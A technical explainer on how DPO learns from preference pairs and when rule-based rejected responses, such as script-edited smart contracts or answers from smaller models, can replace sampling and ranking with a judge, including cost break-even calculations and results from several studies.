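# Cheap preference pairs for DPO: when rule-based negatives can replace sampling and ranking

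## What DPO learns from a pair of responses

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a better response (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response, or negative). Developers usually apply DPO to a model that has already been trained on example answers to follow instructions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

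In the original recipe, the starting model writes two responses to each prompt and people mark the one they prefer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that in most popular datasets a strong model now does the rating. This model, called a judge, costs less than people, but somebody still has to generate several responses per prompt and run the judge on all of them. A shortcut is to produce the worse response by a fixed rule, such as deleting a line from a good program or using a weaker model's answer. Whether this is good enough depends first on what DPO learns from a pair, which is rather little.

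### The loss and its gradient

DPO uses two copies of the same model. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the copy being trained, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the starting model, and DPO measures the policy's changes relative to it. Each copy assigns a probability to any response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Since a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and a gain of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

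For each response the quantity that matters is the log-ratio between the two copies:

$$\rho_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero at the start of training, when the copies are identical, and positive once the policy has made the response more likely than it was. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (w and l for winner and loser), the DPO loss is

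$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets the positive constant $\beta$, commonly to 0.1. The margin of a pair is the expression inside $\sigma$, which is $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios.

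The formula comes from the RLHF objective, which is to find the policy that earns the highest reward $r(x,y)$ after a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. The optimal policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ divided by a normalising term $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\rho + \beta\log Z(x)$. They then use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response is preferred to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the difference, leaving no information about how good either response is in absolute terms.

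What a training step does is easier to read from the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta[\rho_\theta(x,y_l)-\rho_\theta(x,y_w)]\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the last bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The $\sigma$ term in front is a weight that is large while the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split the gradient into a positive and a negative part and note that both carry this weight. At the first step every log-ratio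 is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half, whether a careful judge or a crude rule produced it. At a margin of 3 the weight is about 0.05, so the pair contributes very little to the gradient.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, partway through training, the policy's log-probability is 2 nats higher than the reference model's for the chosen response and 5 nats lower for the rejected one. The gap is 7 nats, so the margin is 0.7 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.7) \approx -\log 0.67 \approx 0.40$, down from 0.69 at the start. If the chosen response had instead lost 3 nats and the rejected one 10, the gap would again be 7, so the margin, the loss and the weight on the next step would all be the same. But the chosen response is about seven times as likely as it was at the start in the first case, and only about a twentieth as likely in the second.

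The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero is therefore enough to minimise the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen response's probability while its lead over the rejected response grows. It can happen even though the gradient includes a term that pushes the chosen response's probability up, because both responses' probabilities depend on the same parameters.

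### What the loss leaves out

In the short code version that Lambert prints, the loss for a pair needs four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under each of the two models. It has no input for why one response was preferred or by how much, so the loss is the same whether a judge scored the responses 9 and 2 or 9 and 8. A judge's scores affect DPO only through the selection of pairs and the order within each. A rule can therefore replace a judge, but it has to get the order right and supply two texts whose difference is worth learning.

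Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, make the point precisely. Write $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ for the distribution from which the chosen responses come and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ for that of the rejected ones. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

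The formula matches the RLHF solution, with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ in place of the reward. DPO therefore rewards whatever is more frequent among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, regardless of why. When $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is raised to the power 10, so a response twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones has its reference probability multiplied by about a thousand before normalisation. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the reference probabilities cancel and the optimum is the distribution of chosen responses.

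A short training run may not get close to this optimum. The proof also assumes that the chosen and rejected responses come independently from their distributions, which is false when the rejected response is an edited version of the chosen one. For such pairs, the formula is only a guide to the mechanism.

DPO can amplify a small difference between two responses far beyond what either contains, as an experiment in Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, shows. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which produced an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response, to prefer responses with more headings. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading.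 Reversing the order lowered the average to 1.1, and using three headings in both responses left it at about 6. Neither response in the training pairs had as many headings as the model already produced, so the rise can only have come from the contrast between them. The pairs favoured more headings but set no limit on the number. The same would apply to an artefact, a feature that predicts which response is chosen but isn't part of the intended preference.

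### What counts as a rule

In this literature, "rule-based" can mean using a rule to generate the rejected text, to order two responses by their source, or to check responses that a model has already sampled. The savings differ between these uses. In the table, "samples" means the responses a model must generate for each prompt to supply the rejected response.

| Method | Where the rejected text comes from | What makes it the rejected one | Samples | Judge |
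|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit negative | A fixed alteration of a good response | The alteration | None | No |
| Instructed corruption | A model told to go wrong in a stated way | The instruction | One | No |
| Size rule | A smaller model than the one behind the chosen response | Model size | One | No |
| Checked samples | The policy or another model | A unit test or answer key | Usually several | No |
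| Sampling and ranking | The policy or other models | Scores from a judge or reward model | Several | Yes |

The last row is the standard that the others have to match. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, the developers sampled four responses per prompt from the model they were about to train. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored all four, and the highest and lowest scorers became the chosen and rejected responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scheme as conventional practice, typically with five samples per prompt and a reward model as the scorer. A rule-based negative, by contrast, is one that a fixed rule has produced or assigned, with no judge scoring the individual pair. Pipelines that sample and rank often contain rules as well. For safety prompts, the LLM-jp-4 developers kept a pair only if its two scores differed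 by at least one point, but the negatives were not rule-based because the judge still scored every response.

The purest example of a rule-written rejected response is the edit negative, which is the chosen response with a flaw added. *RAPO-Sol* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) trains models to write smart contracts, programs that hold and move assets on a blockchain. In one example, the chosen response is a withdrawal function that first checks that the caller owns the contract. A script deletes this check to make the rejected response, which would let anyone empty the contract. We can be sure which response is better as long as we accept that the deletion did harm. The two responses are identical up to the deleted line, so their log-probabilities for that part cancel when DPO subtracts one from the other. The loss therefore depends only on the text from the cut onward, which is about as close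 as DPO gets to showing the model why one response is worse.

The size rule orders a pair by which model wrote each response, without editing the text. In their main recipe, Geng and colleagues take responses to the same prompt from Qwen 2.5 3B and its smaller sibling, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always mark the larger model's response as chosen. The smaller model will sometimes have written the better answer, so some pairs will be ordered wrongly. They accept this as noise because the larger model is better on average. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, use a slightly wider category, in which the order can come from any prior ranking of the two sources by strength, such as their places on a public leaderboard. Size is one such ranking, and the easiest to look up. The two responses may differ in every sentence, so this kind of pair isolates the difference that matters much less well than a pair made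 by editing.

**Checking sampled responses.** This method applies the rule after the model has written its responses. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to give a verdict on an action in a graphical interface, based on screenshots from before and after the action. The student model writes five responses for each case. Those whose verdict matches a known label go into a chosen pool, and those with the opposite verdict go into a rejected pool. This requires no judge, but it still requires sampling, and some of the samples go unused. A case yields no pair when all its eligible responses fall into the same pool, and 880 training cases produced 559 pairs. The rule also checks only the verdict, so a response with the right verdict and a muddled explanation still counts as chosen.

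A check of this kind therefore replaces only the judge, while the edit and the size rule also remove the need for repeated sampling. Some recipes combine these uses. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take rejected responses from a model smaller than the one in training, but keep only those that fail a unit test (for code) or an answer check (for mathematics). The test confirms that the smaller model's response is worse, which removes the noise that Geng and colleagues tolerate. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of information extraction, combines all three uses. Where possible, its rejected response is a wrong answer from a 1-billion-parameter model, checked against the correct one. If the small model produces nothing suitable, the study uses a minimally corrupted version of the correct answer instead.

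Instructed corruption falls between rule-based edits and full sampling and ranking. The preference order is known before any text is written, as with an edit, but a model still has to write the text. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) starts from correct tool calls, the formatted requests a language model uses to operate outside software, and has a model introduce specific errors from a checklist. *RLCD* (2023), an earlier related method, runs one model under two opposed prompts, one encouraging a trait such as harmlessness and one discouraging it, and labels the first output as preferred without scoring either. Its pairs train a reward model for RLHF rather than a policy by DPO, but the same construction can be used for DPO. A model may fail to make the mistake it was told to make, or may make others too, whereas a script reliably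 makes the specified edit.

### On-policy and off-policy responses

A response is on-policy if the model being trained sampled it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else. Samples from the starting model are fully on-policy only at the first step, when the policy and the reference model are the same, and become slightly less so with each update. The four responses per prompt in LLM-jp-4 are on-policy in the looser, everyday sense that the starting model sampled them. Online variants of DPO keep the responses on-policy by sampling new ones from the current policy, which takes more compute.

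"On-policy" describes a single response, so one response in a pair can be on-policy while the other is off-policy. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so only the chosen responses were on-policy. An edit negative is off-policy even if the script edited one of the policy's own responses, because the policy never produced the edited version.

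*P²-DPO* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which a response is on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds some small constant. This definition can include slightly edited responses, which the strict one excludes even though the model could well have written them. However, it is harder to apply because a response's probability falls with each token, so a fixed threshold would admit many short responses and exclude long ones that the model had just sampled.

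## What sampling and ranking costs, and what it buys

In sampling and ranking, developers collect prompts, generate several responses to each, score the responses, select a pair, and filter out pairs that look unreliable. Generation and scoring account for most of the expense, and both grow with the number of prompts. A rule takes time to write, but applying it to another prompt takes very little compute. Which method is cheaper therefore depends on the size of the dataset and on where the good responses come from.

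### The pipeline in practice

The example with the best-documented costs is Tülu 3, a family of open language models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. According to Geng and colleagues, the developers started with 271,000 varied prompts. Strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the responses. These models have about nine times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on the data. GPT-4o, then a frontier model, scored the responses. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and one of the lower-scoring responses became the rejected one.

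The GPT-4o scoring alone cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents a prompt. Generating the responses added substantial computation. The size rule, with a 3-billion-parameter model writing the chosen responses, needs only about 6% of the original computation.

In the conventional scheme that Xiao and colleagues describe, and in LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model family from October 2026, the responses are sampled from the policy itself, so developers don't have to run larger models to generate them. After gpt-oss-120b scored the four samples for each prompt, the LLM-jp-4 developers dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This kind of filter stops DPO from training the policy to favor longer responses, but it also increases the compute used per remaining pair, by a third if it discards a quarter of the pairs.

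Licences can restrict the choice of judge too. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, build training data only with models whose open-source licences are compatible with their release plans, which excludes GPT, Claude and Llama models. They also reject other people's datasets, even permissively licensed ones, if an excluded model helped to make them. Tülu 3's preference data would fail this test because Llama models wrote some of the responses and GPT-4o scored them. Developers who use an open judge pay for computing time instead of a fee per request.

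*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) trained small models to propose engine designs. Sampling was the slowest step. Generating 16 designs for each of 1,000 requirements with a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 4.5 hours on A100 hardware, or roughly one second per design. A DPO run took about 2.5 hours. Labelling all 16,000 designs took only 20 seconds on 20 processor cores because an ordinary program could check them, whereas an essay or a piece of advice needs a judge.

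### When a rule pays for itself

Suppose that there are $N$ prompts and each gives one preference pair. Sampling and ranking generates $n$ responses per prompt at a cost of $g$ each and judges them at a cost of $j$ each:

$$C_{\text{rank}} = N\,n\,(g + j)$$

A rule has a fixed cost $R$ for writing and testing it. Each pair then costs $a$ to obtain a good response, $s$ to produce the rejected one and $k$ to check the result:

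$$C_{\text{rule}} = R + N\,(a + s + k)$$

The cost of collecting prompts is the same for both, so it drops out. Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even number of prompts:

$$N^{*} = \frac{R}{n(g + j) - (a + s + k)}$$

The rule is cheaper above $N^{*}$. If the denominator is zero or negative, the rule is never cheaper, however large the dataset. For a script that edits text, $s$ is close to zero. Under the size rule, $a$ is the cost of one response from the larger model and $s$ is the cost of one from the smaller model.

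Suppose a pipeline samples five responses per prompt and has Tülu 3's judging cost of 3.7 cents a prompt. If an A100 costs $2 an hour and each response takes one second, generating the five responses costs about 0.3 cents, for a total of 4.0 cents a prompt. Suppose also that setting up the rule takes ten hours of programming at $80 an hour, plus $200 for people to read a sample of the edited pairs, which comes to $1,000. An automatic check, such as whether the edited program still compiles, adds 0.1 cents a pair.

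| Situation | Sampling and ranking, cents per prompt | Rule, cents per prompt | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses already exist | 4.0 | 0.1 | About 25,600 prompts |
| A strong model writes one good response per prompt, for 1 cent | 4.0 | 1.1 | About 34,500 prompts |
| The good response is the best of five ranked samples | 4.0 | 4.1 | Never |
| Good responses already exist, and judging costs a tenth as much | 0.67 | 0.1 | About 175,000 prompts |

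These prices are illustrative, and the generation cost comes from a very small model, but the third row doesn't depend on them. A developer who has already paid to sample and rank five responses has both the best and the worst of them, which can serve as the chosen and rejected responses. Editing the best one to make the rejected response can't save money, though it may still produce a more useful pair.

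Edit negatives are therefore cheap mainly where good responses already exist, such as a library of working programs or the example answers from supervised fine-tuning. The rule in the first row would save about $9,600 on a dataset the size of Tülu 3's. The rule in the last row would save only about $500, which a few more hours of debugging would use up. The financial case for rules weakens as judges become cheaper.

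The 1,000 dollars spent on the rule is a one-off cost if the same script works for later datasets, whereas a developer who wants on-policy responses in every round of training has to sample and judge again each time. With either method, the cost per pair doubles if only half the prompts yield a usable pair.

The main weakness of the calculation is that it counts all pairs as equally useful. If two rule-based pairs improve the model only as much as one ranked pair, the rule's cost per prompt should double, and the longer training run costs extra. Doubling the 0.1 cents in the first row barely matters. But if a rule trains the model to do the wrong thing, no number of additional pairs will make up for it.

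### More samples do not always make better pairs

If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of five samples is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77 above, and the best of 200 is 2.75 above. Going from five samples to 200 takes 40 times as much sampling and scoring. It raises the best score by about 1.6 standard deviations on average and lowers the worst score by the same amount.

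Xiao and colleagues tested whether DPO benefits from this wider gap. They started with a base and an instruction-tuned model from each of the Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B families. They increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, always training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The instruction-tuned Llama's results declined as the number of samples rose. The base Llama's results fluctuated without a clear gain, and the base Mistral's didn't clearly improve either. The instruction-tuned Mistral improved slightly, then fell back.

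To find out which response in the pair was at fault, they drew 200 samples per prompt and kept the highest scorer, the lowest scorer, and the responses closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven responses. The best rejected response was usually the one two standard deviations below the mean, not the lowest scorer. Pairing it with a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean gave the instruction-tuned Llama a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 percentage points higher than the conventional pairing of the highest and lowest scorers.

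Pairs that were too similar did far worse. When the rejected response was itself one standard deviation above the mean, the same model's win rate was 34.6%. Yet none of the 21 types of pair left a model worse than it was before DPO. The best-and-worst pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which suggests that they were very easy to tell apart and that the models overfitted to them. A low DPO loss is therefore poor evidence that the pairs are good.

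Their practical recipe is to use the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all $n$ as the chosen one. Performance rises with $n$, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as approximating the response two standard deviations below the mean, but under a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below. The recipe may work mainly because it avoids the extreme failures that turn up among 200 samples. Either way, the money spent on sampling more than five responses goes towards improving the chosen one, since five are enough to find the rejected one.

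### A good selector can build poor training pairs

How a developer combines the scores can matter more than the number of responses scored. In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, each engine design had to be feasible to print and match a mass budget. A learned critic scored each design on both requirements. For each requirement, the four top-ranked designs out of 16 became chosen responses and the four bottom-ranked became rejected responses, giving 4,000 pairs.

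One study compared several ways of combining each design's feasibility and mass scores into one ranking, keeping the designs, critic, number of pairs and training settings the same. One rule added the scores. Another, the hard gate, put every design with less than a 50% predicted chance of being feasible at the bottom and ranked the rest by mass. Before DPO, 2.6% of the model's designs met both requirements. This rose to 13.4% after DPO on the summed ranking and 31.1% after DPO on the gated ranking, so switching from the sum to the gate more than doubled the success rate without any further sampling.

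The ranking that was best at picking out good designs produced poor training pairs. To find that ranking, the researchers added the scores with 13 different weights on feasibility and tested each weight on 500 separate requirements. With the best weight, 0.005, the top pick out of 16 met both requirements 23.8% of the time, against 9.0% for equal weights. They trained a model on pairs from each ranking and used the same method to select the best of 16 designs from each trained model. The selected design met both requirements in 57.1% of cases for pairs built with the 0.005 weight, 59.6% for equal weights and 75.8% for the hard gate.

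The contents of the pairs explain the result, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses, while a selector only has to find one good one. With the best selector, 35% of chosen designs and 22% of rejected ones were feasible, so the pairs taught the model little about feasibility. Equal weights had the opposite problem, because 65% of chosen designs and 1.5% of rejected ones were feasible but the two groups had similar mass errors. The hard gate and a weight of 0.1 both produced pairs that differed clearly on both requirements. Although the 0.1 weight had been one of the worst selectors, the model trained on its pairs reached 77.0%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the gate.

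The size of this effect depends on the task. On grade-school mathematics problems, where the two criteria were a correct answer and the right format, the sum and the gate selected almost the same pairs. Strong contrast on both criteria also doesn't guarantee good results. In a task about processing heart recordings on small devices, one model trained on a high-contrast ranking reached 52.3%, against 71.5% with the gate, because it had learned a solution that ignored the details of each request. Comparing the chosen and rejected responses on every criterion is still an easy check to make before training, including for rule-based pairs.

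### Stopping early

If every prompt gets the same number of samples, prompts whose responses are all similar take as much compute as prompts whose responses vary widely in quality. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with three samples and then deciding after each response whether to draw another. The method estimates the mean and spread of the scores and calculates how much further sampling is likely to improve on the best score so far. It stops when the expected improvement falls below a cost the developer sets, which can reflect the actual price of a sample.

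Most of the tests concern choosing an answer when a model is in use, not making training data. On math problems with Qwen2.5-7B, the method used an average of 6.5 samples instead of 32, and accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.0%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gave less consistent responses, so the method needed an average of 15.8 samples. Sampling one response at a time is slow, but generating them in batches of four more than doubled the speed and raised the Llama average only to 17.2.

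A smaller test used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over seven rounds, on pairs built from the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. One version always drew 16 samples per problem, while an adaptive version drew between 3 and 16. Their accuracy was comparable throughout, and the adaptive version needed fewer samples as training went on and the model became more consistent.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the fixed version ranked responses by a reward model's score alone, while the adaptive version also used an answer key to raise the scores of responses with the correct final answer and lower the others. Some of the adaptive version's success may be due to this better ranking. The stopping rule also depends only on the best response, whereas DPO needs a useful rejected response too. If the first three samples are nearly identical, the method stops early and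 leaves a pair with very little contrast.

Even so, adaptive stopping makes sampling more competitive. In the worked example above, cutting the average from five samples to three lowers the cost from 4.0 to 2.4 cents a prompt. A rule that edits existing responses would then need about 43,500 prompts to break even, instead of 25,600.

### When the wanted response is rare

Sampling can only find behaviour the model already shows some of the time. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models to challenge users who were in the wrong, instead of endorsing whatever they had done. Of 1,000 replies by Qwen3-8B to requests for general advice, only 115 took an explicit stance, and 82.6% of those endorsed the user, which leaves about 20 replies (2%) that challenged the user.

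At that rate, it takes 50 samples on average to find one such reply. Ten samples would have an 18% chance of including one, and about 150 would have a 95% chance. These figures assume that every prompt has the same 2% rate, but some will have a higher rate and others may almost never produce a challenge. A fixed number of samples per prompt would therefore leave many of the low-rate prompts without a usable pair.

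They got around this by drawing ten candidates per prompt from three sources: ordinary replies, replies from the point of view of someone the user's behaviour affected, and replies written after the model had retold the user's story from another person's perspective. In a random sample of 500 candidates from the first round of training, 43 (8.6%) challenged the user. The two percentages come from different sets of prompts, so the improvement is only approximate. By the third round, 118 out of 500 did, because training itself had made the wanted behaviour more common.

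Varied candidates were not enough to reduce sycophancy without the extra computation used to judge them. In the full method, the model simulates the people involved in each situation and rejects any reply that at least one of them finds unacceptable. Training on these judgements lowered the share of explicit-stance replies that endorsed the user from 82.6% to 48.6%, close to the 49.6% for human advisers. When the model instead simply stated which of two candidates it preferred, with everything else the same, the share rose slightly to 88.9%. Some of the computation used for judging can be shared between models, since the pairs made with the 8-billion-parameter model also reduced sycophancy in a 32-billion-parameter one.

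A rule for making rejected responses would save almost nothing in this case, because the model's ordinary replies already supply plenty of them. Chosen responses are scarce, and at the worked example's price of 0.8 cents to generate and judge one sample, finding one challenging reply among ordinary ones would cost about 40 cents, ten times the cost of an entire pair in the table's first row.

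## Making a rejected response by editing a good one

When good responses already exist, damaging them with a script is the cheapest way to get negatives. But the policy learns only from the difference between the two versions, so if the edit is badly chosen, it may learn nothing or learn the wrong thing.

A valid edit negative has to be worse than the original in the respect the developer cares about, but it also has to remain a plausible response. A trained model would hardly ever write a contract full of gibberish, so learning to avoid one achieves little.

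*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), a study of search systems, has a precise definition of being worse in one respect. It treats a document's relevance to a query as a list of requirements that must all hold. A good negative breaks exactly one of them and keeps the rest. Applied to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the definition reads

$$\text{good}(x,y) = 1 \iff \phi_1(x,y) = \phi_2(x,y) = \dots = \phi_K(x,y) = 1$$

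where $\phi_k$ is 1 if the response meets requirement $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The edit should turn a single $\phi_k$ from 1 to 0. In the withdrawal function from *RAPO-Sol*, the requirements might be that the function pays out the full balance, pays it to the given address, lets only the owner do this, and stops if the payment fails. Deleting the owner check breaks only the requirement about the owner. A language model that simply has to write a bad example, without such a list, breaks requirements in an uncontrolled way.

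Editing a good response does not always make it worse. Software engineers have long tested whether a test suite catches errors by making small deliberate changes to a program, producing versions called mutants. *Mutation Testing for Ethereum Smart Contract* (2019) used ten general-purpose types of edit to produce 1,451 mutants, and 204 of them (14%) behaved exactly like the original. For edits that insert an arithmetic operator, the share was 26%, because the operator was often applied to a variable that didn't affect the result. Using one of these equivalent mutants as the rejected response would mark one of two equally good programs as worse.

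Running the code solves most of this problem. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) used pairs of correct and incorrect programs to study how models represent the difference internally. A script parsed each correct program, applied one of 20 small edits that keep the syntax valid, and ran the benchmark's tests on the result. An edited program went into the dataset only if it failed a test. This also discards broken programs that the tests miss, but that matters little when a script can easily make more edits.

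Even an edit that makes a response worse can leave a pattern that identifies it as the rejected one. If the script always deletes something, the rejected response is always shorter, and the policy can learn to write longer responses instead of better ones. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* reduces this risk by making replacements, which swap a right item for a wrong one, the largest share of its negatives. When it has to build a negative itself, it takes the wrong items from the same pair of stories as the right ones, which keeps them plausible. If it can't build a valid negative for an example, it drops the example.

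### How RAPO-Sol damages a contract

In RAPO-Sol, Wang and colleagues start from SolidityBench, a collection of 5,470 real contracts in Solidity, the main programming language for the Ethereum blockchain. Each contract comes with a description of what it should do. Descriptions average 62 tokens and contracts average about 1,740 tokens and 19 functions, so the model has to write a long program from a short description. The existing contract is the chosen response, and a script makes the rejected one.

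The script begins by finding what they call anchors, which are places where a small change is likely to alter what the contract does. There are four types:

- conditions, such as a `require` statement that stops the transaction if a test fails
- visibility keywords, which control who can call a function or read a variable
- data and context terms, such as `msg.sender`, the address of whoever is calling the function
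- calls and payments

The withdrawal example has about six anchors. Two are visibility keywords, `public` on the variable that stores the owner's address and `external` on the function. One `require` statement compares `msg.sender` with the owner, and `msg.sender` is also an anchor. A low-level call sends the money, and a final `require` statement checks that the payment went through.

With $N$ anchors, the script edits

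$$m = \min\big(N, \max(1, \lfloor \tau N \rfloor)\big)$$

of them, where $\tau$ is a share that the developer sets and $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down. The main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$. For six anchors, $\lfloor 0.6 \rfloor$ is 0, so the $\max$ raises the number to one. The script picks that anchor at random and applies an edit suited to its type. If it picks the owner check, it may delete the statement, and the result is the contract that anyone can empty. A different random draw would have produced a different flaw.

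A filter then discards candidates that are empty, are identical to the original, have lost the contract declaration or the body of the code, or have obviously unbalanced brackets. It doesn't compile or test the code. A contract with no anchors yields no pair.

The example is simpler than most of the training data. Nearly every function carries a visibility keyword, so an average contract with 19 functions probably has well over 20 anchors. The script makes at least two edits to any contract with 20 or more anchors, and would make six to a contract with 60. Many rejected contracts therefore break several requirements.

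### What the three types of edit achieved

Wang and colleagues compared these domain-specific edits with two simpler types. Surface edits rename variables, insert comments or add unused statements, and mostly leave the code's behaviour unchanged. Generic logic edits flip comparisons, replace arithmetic operators or swap neighbouring statements. Each method produced one rejected response per contract, so the datasets were the same size. The researchers trained three code models of about 7 billion parameters for one epoch each, after supervised fine-tuning in which each training prompt also included a similar contract.

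They used two scores. BLEU counts the short runs of words that a generated contract shares with the existing one. SolidityScore compares the two contracts token by token using a model's internal representations. Each cell in the table gives BLEU, then SolidityScore.

| Training | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 31.8 / 0.659 | 28.2 / 0.638 | 38.7 / 0.672 |
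| Surface edits | 31.9 / 0.654 | 29.2 / 0.642 | 37.7 / 0.668 |
| Generic logic edits | 32.2 / 0.652 | 28.5 / 0.634 | 39.0 / 0.663 |
| Domain-specific edits | 36.4 / 0.693 | 31.6 / 0.677 | 41.3 / 0.707 |

Surface edits had small and mixed effects. Generic logic edits slightly raised BLEU but lowered SolidityScore for all three models. Only the domain-specific edits raised both scores for every model, and by much more. The surface edits serve as a control because training on them used the same good contracts and the same amount of DPO. The larger gains from domain-specific edits must therefore come from the choice of edit and not simply from further training on contracts.

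Raising the share of edited anchors from 0.1 to 0.7 lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's scores to 37.6 and 0.652, below where they had been before DPO. CodeLlama's two scores also fell below their starting points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to heavily edited contracts no longer resembling anything a model would plausibly write. DPO can also fail when the two responses are nearly identical.

Both scores measure similarity to an existing contract. Wang and colleagues did not compile the generated contracts, run them or check them for security holes, and they say that a higher score doesn't guarantee that a contract compiles, runs or is secure. The deleted owner check is roughly a dozen tokens in a contract of about 1,740, so restoring it would barely change BLEU. A gain of 2.5 to 4.6 points must come from wider changes in how the model writes contracts, which may or may not involve including the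 owner check.

SolidityScore also favors the domain-specific edits because it gives extra weight to tokens that are informative in Solidity, including visibility keywords, data-location keywords and payment operations. The domain-specific edits damage exactly these tokens, so DPO trains the policy to get them right, which raises the score. A flipped comparison is usually a bug too, yet training against such bugs lowered the score. That result doesn't show that generic logic edits teach a model less about correct code.

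Wang and colleagues did not include a sampled-and-ranked baseline. They argue that methods relying on compilers or tests are impractical here because many of the contracts depend on missing files. But a judge model could still have ranked several sampled contracts without compiling or testing them. Their results show that some edits work better than others by these scores, but not how any of them compares with sampling and ranking.

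### Do the edits always make the code worse?

The list of edits in RAPO-Sol mixes serious security holes with changes that hardly matter.

| Edit | Effect | Is the result worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the owner check | Anyone can call the function | Yes, unless another check does the same job |
| `msg.sender` to `tx.origin` | The check looks at whoever started the transaction, not the immediate caller | Yes in an owner check, since a malicious contract that the owner uses can now pass it |
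| Delete the check after a low-level call | A failed payment goes unnoticed | Usually |
| `transfer()` to `send()` | A failed payment returns "false" instead of stopping the transaction | Yes, if the code ignores the returned value |
| `amount <= balance` to `amount < balance` | Nobody can withdraw the whole balance | Usually, but it is a functional fault and not a security hole |
| `internal` to `public`, on a function | Outsiders can call it | Badly, if it moves money; hardly at all, if it only does a calculation |
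| `private` to `public`, on a variable | Other contracts can read the value | Rarely |
| `calldata` to `memory` | The program copies its input before using it | Slightly, because it costs more to run |

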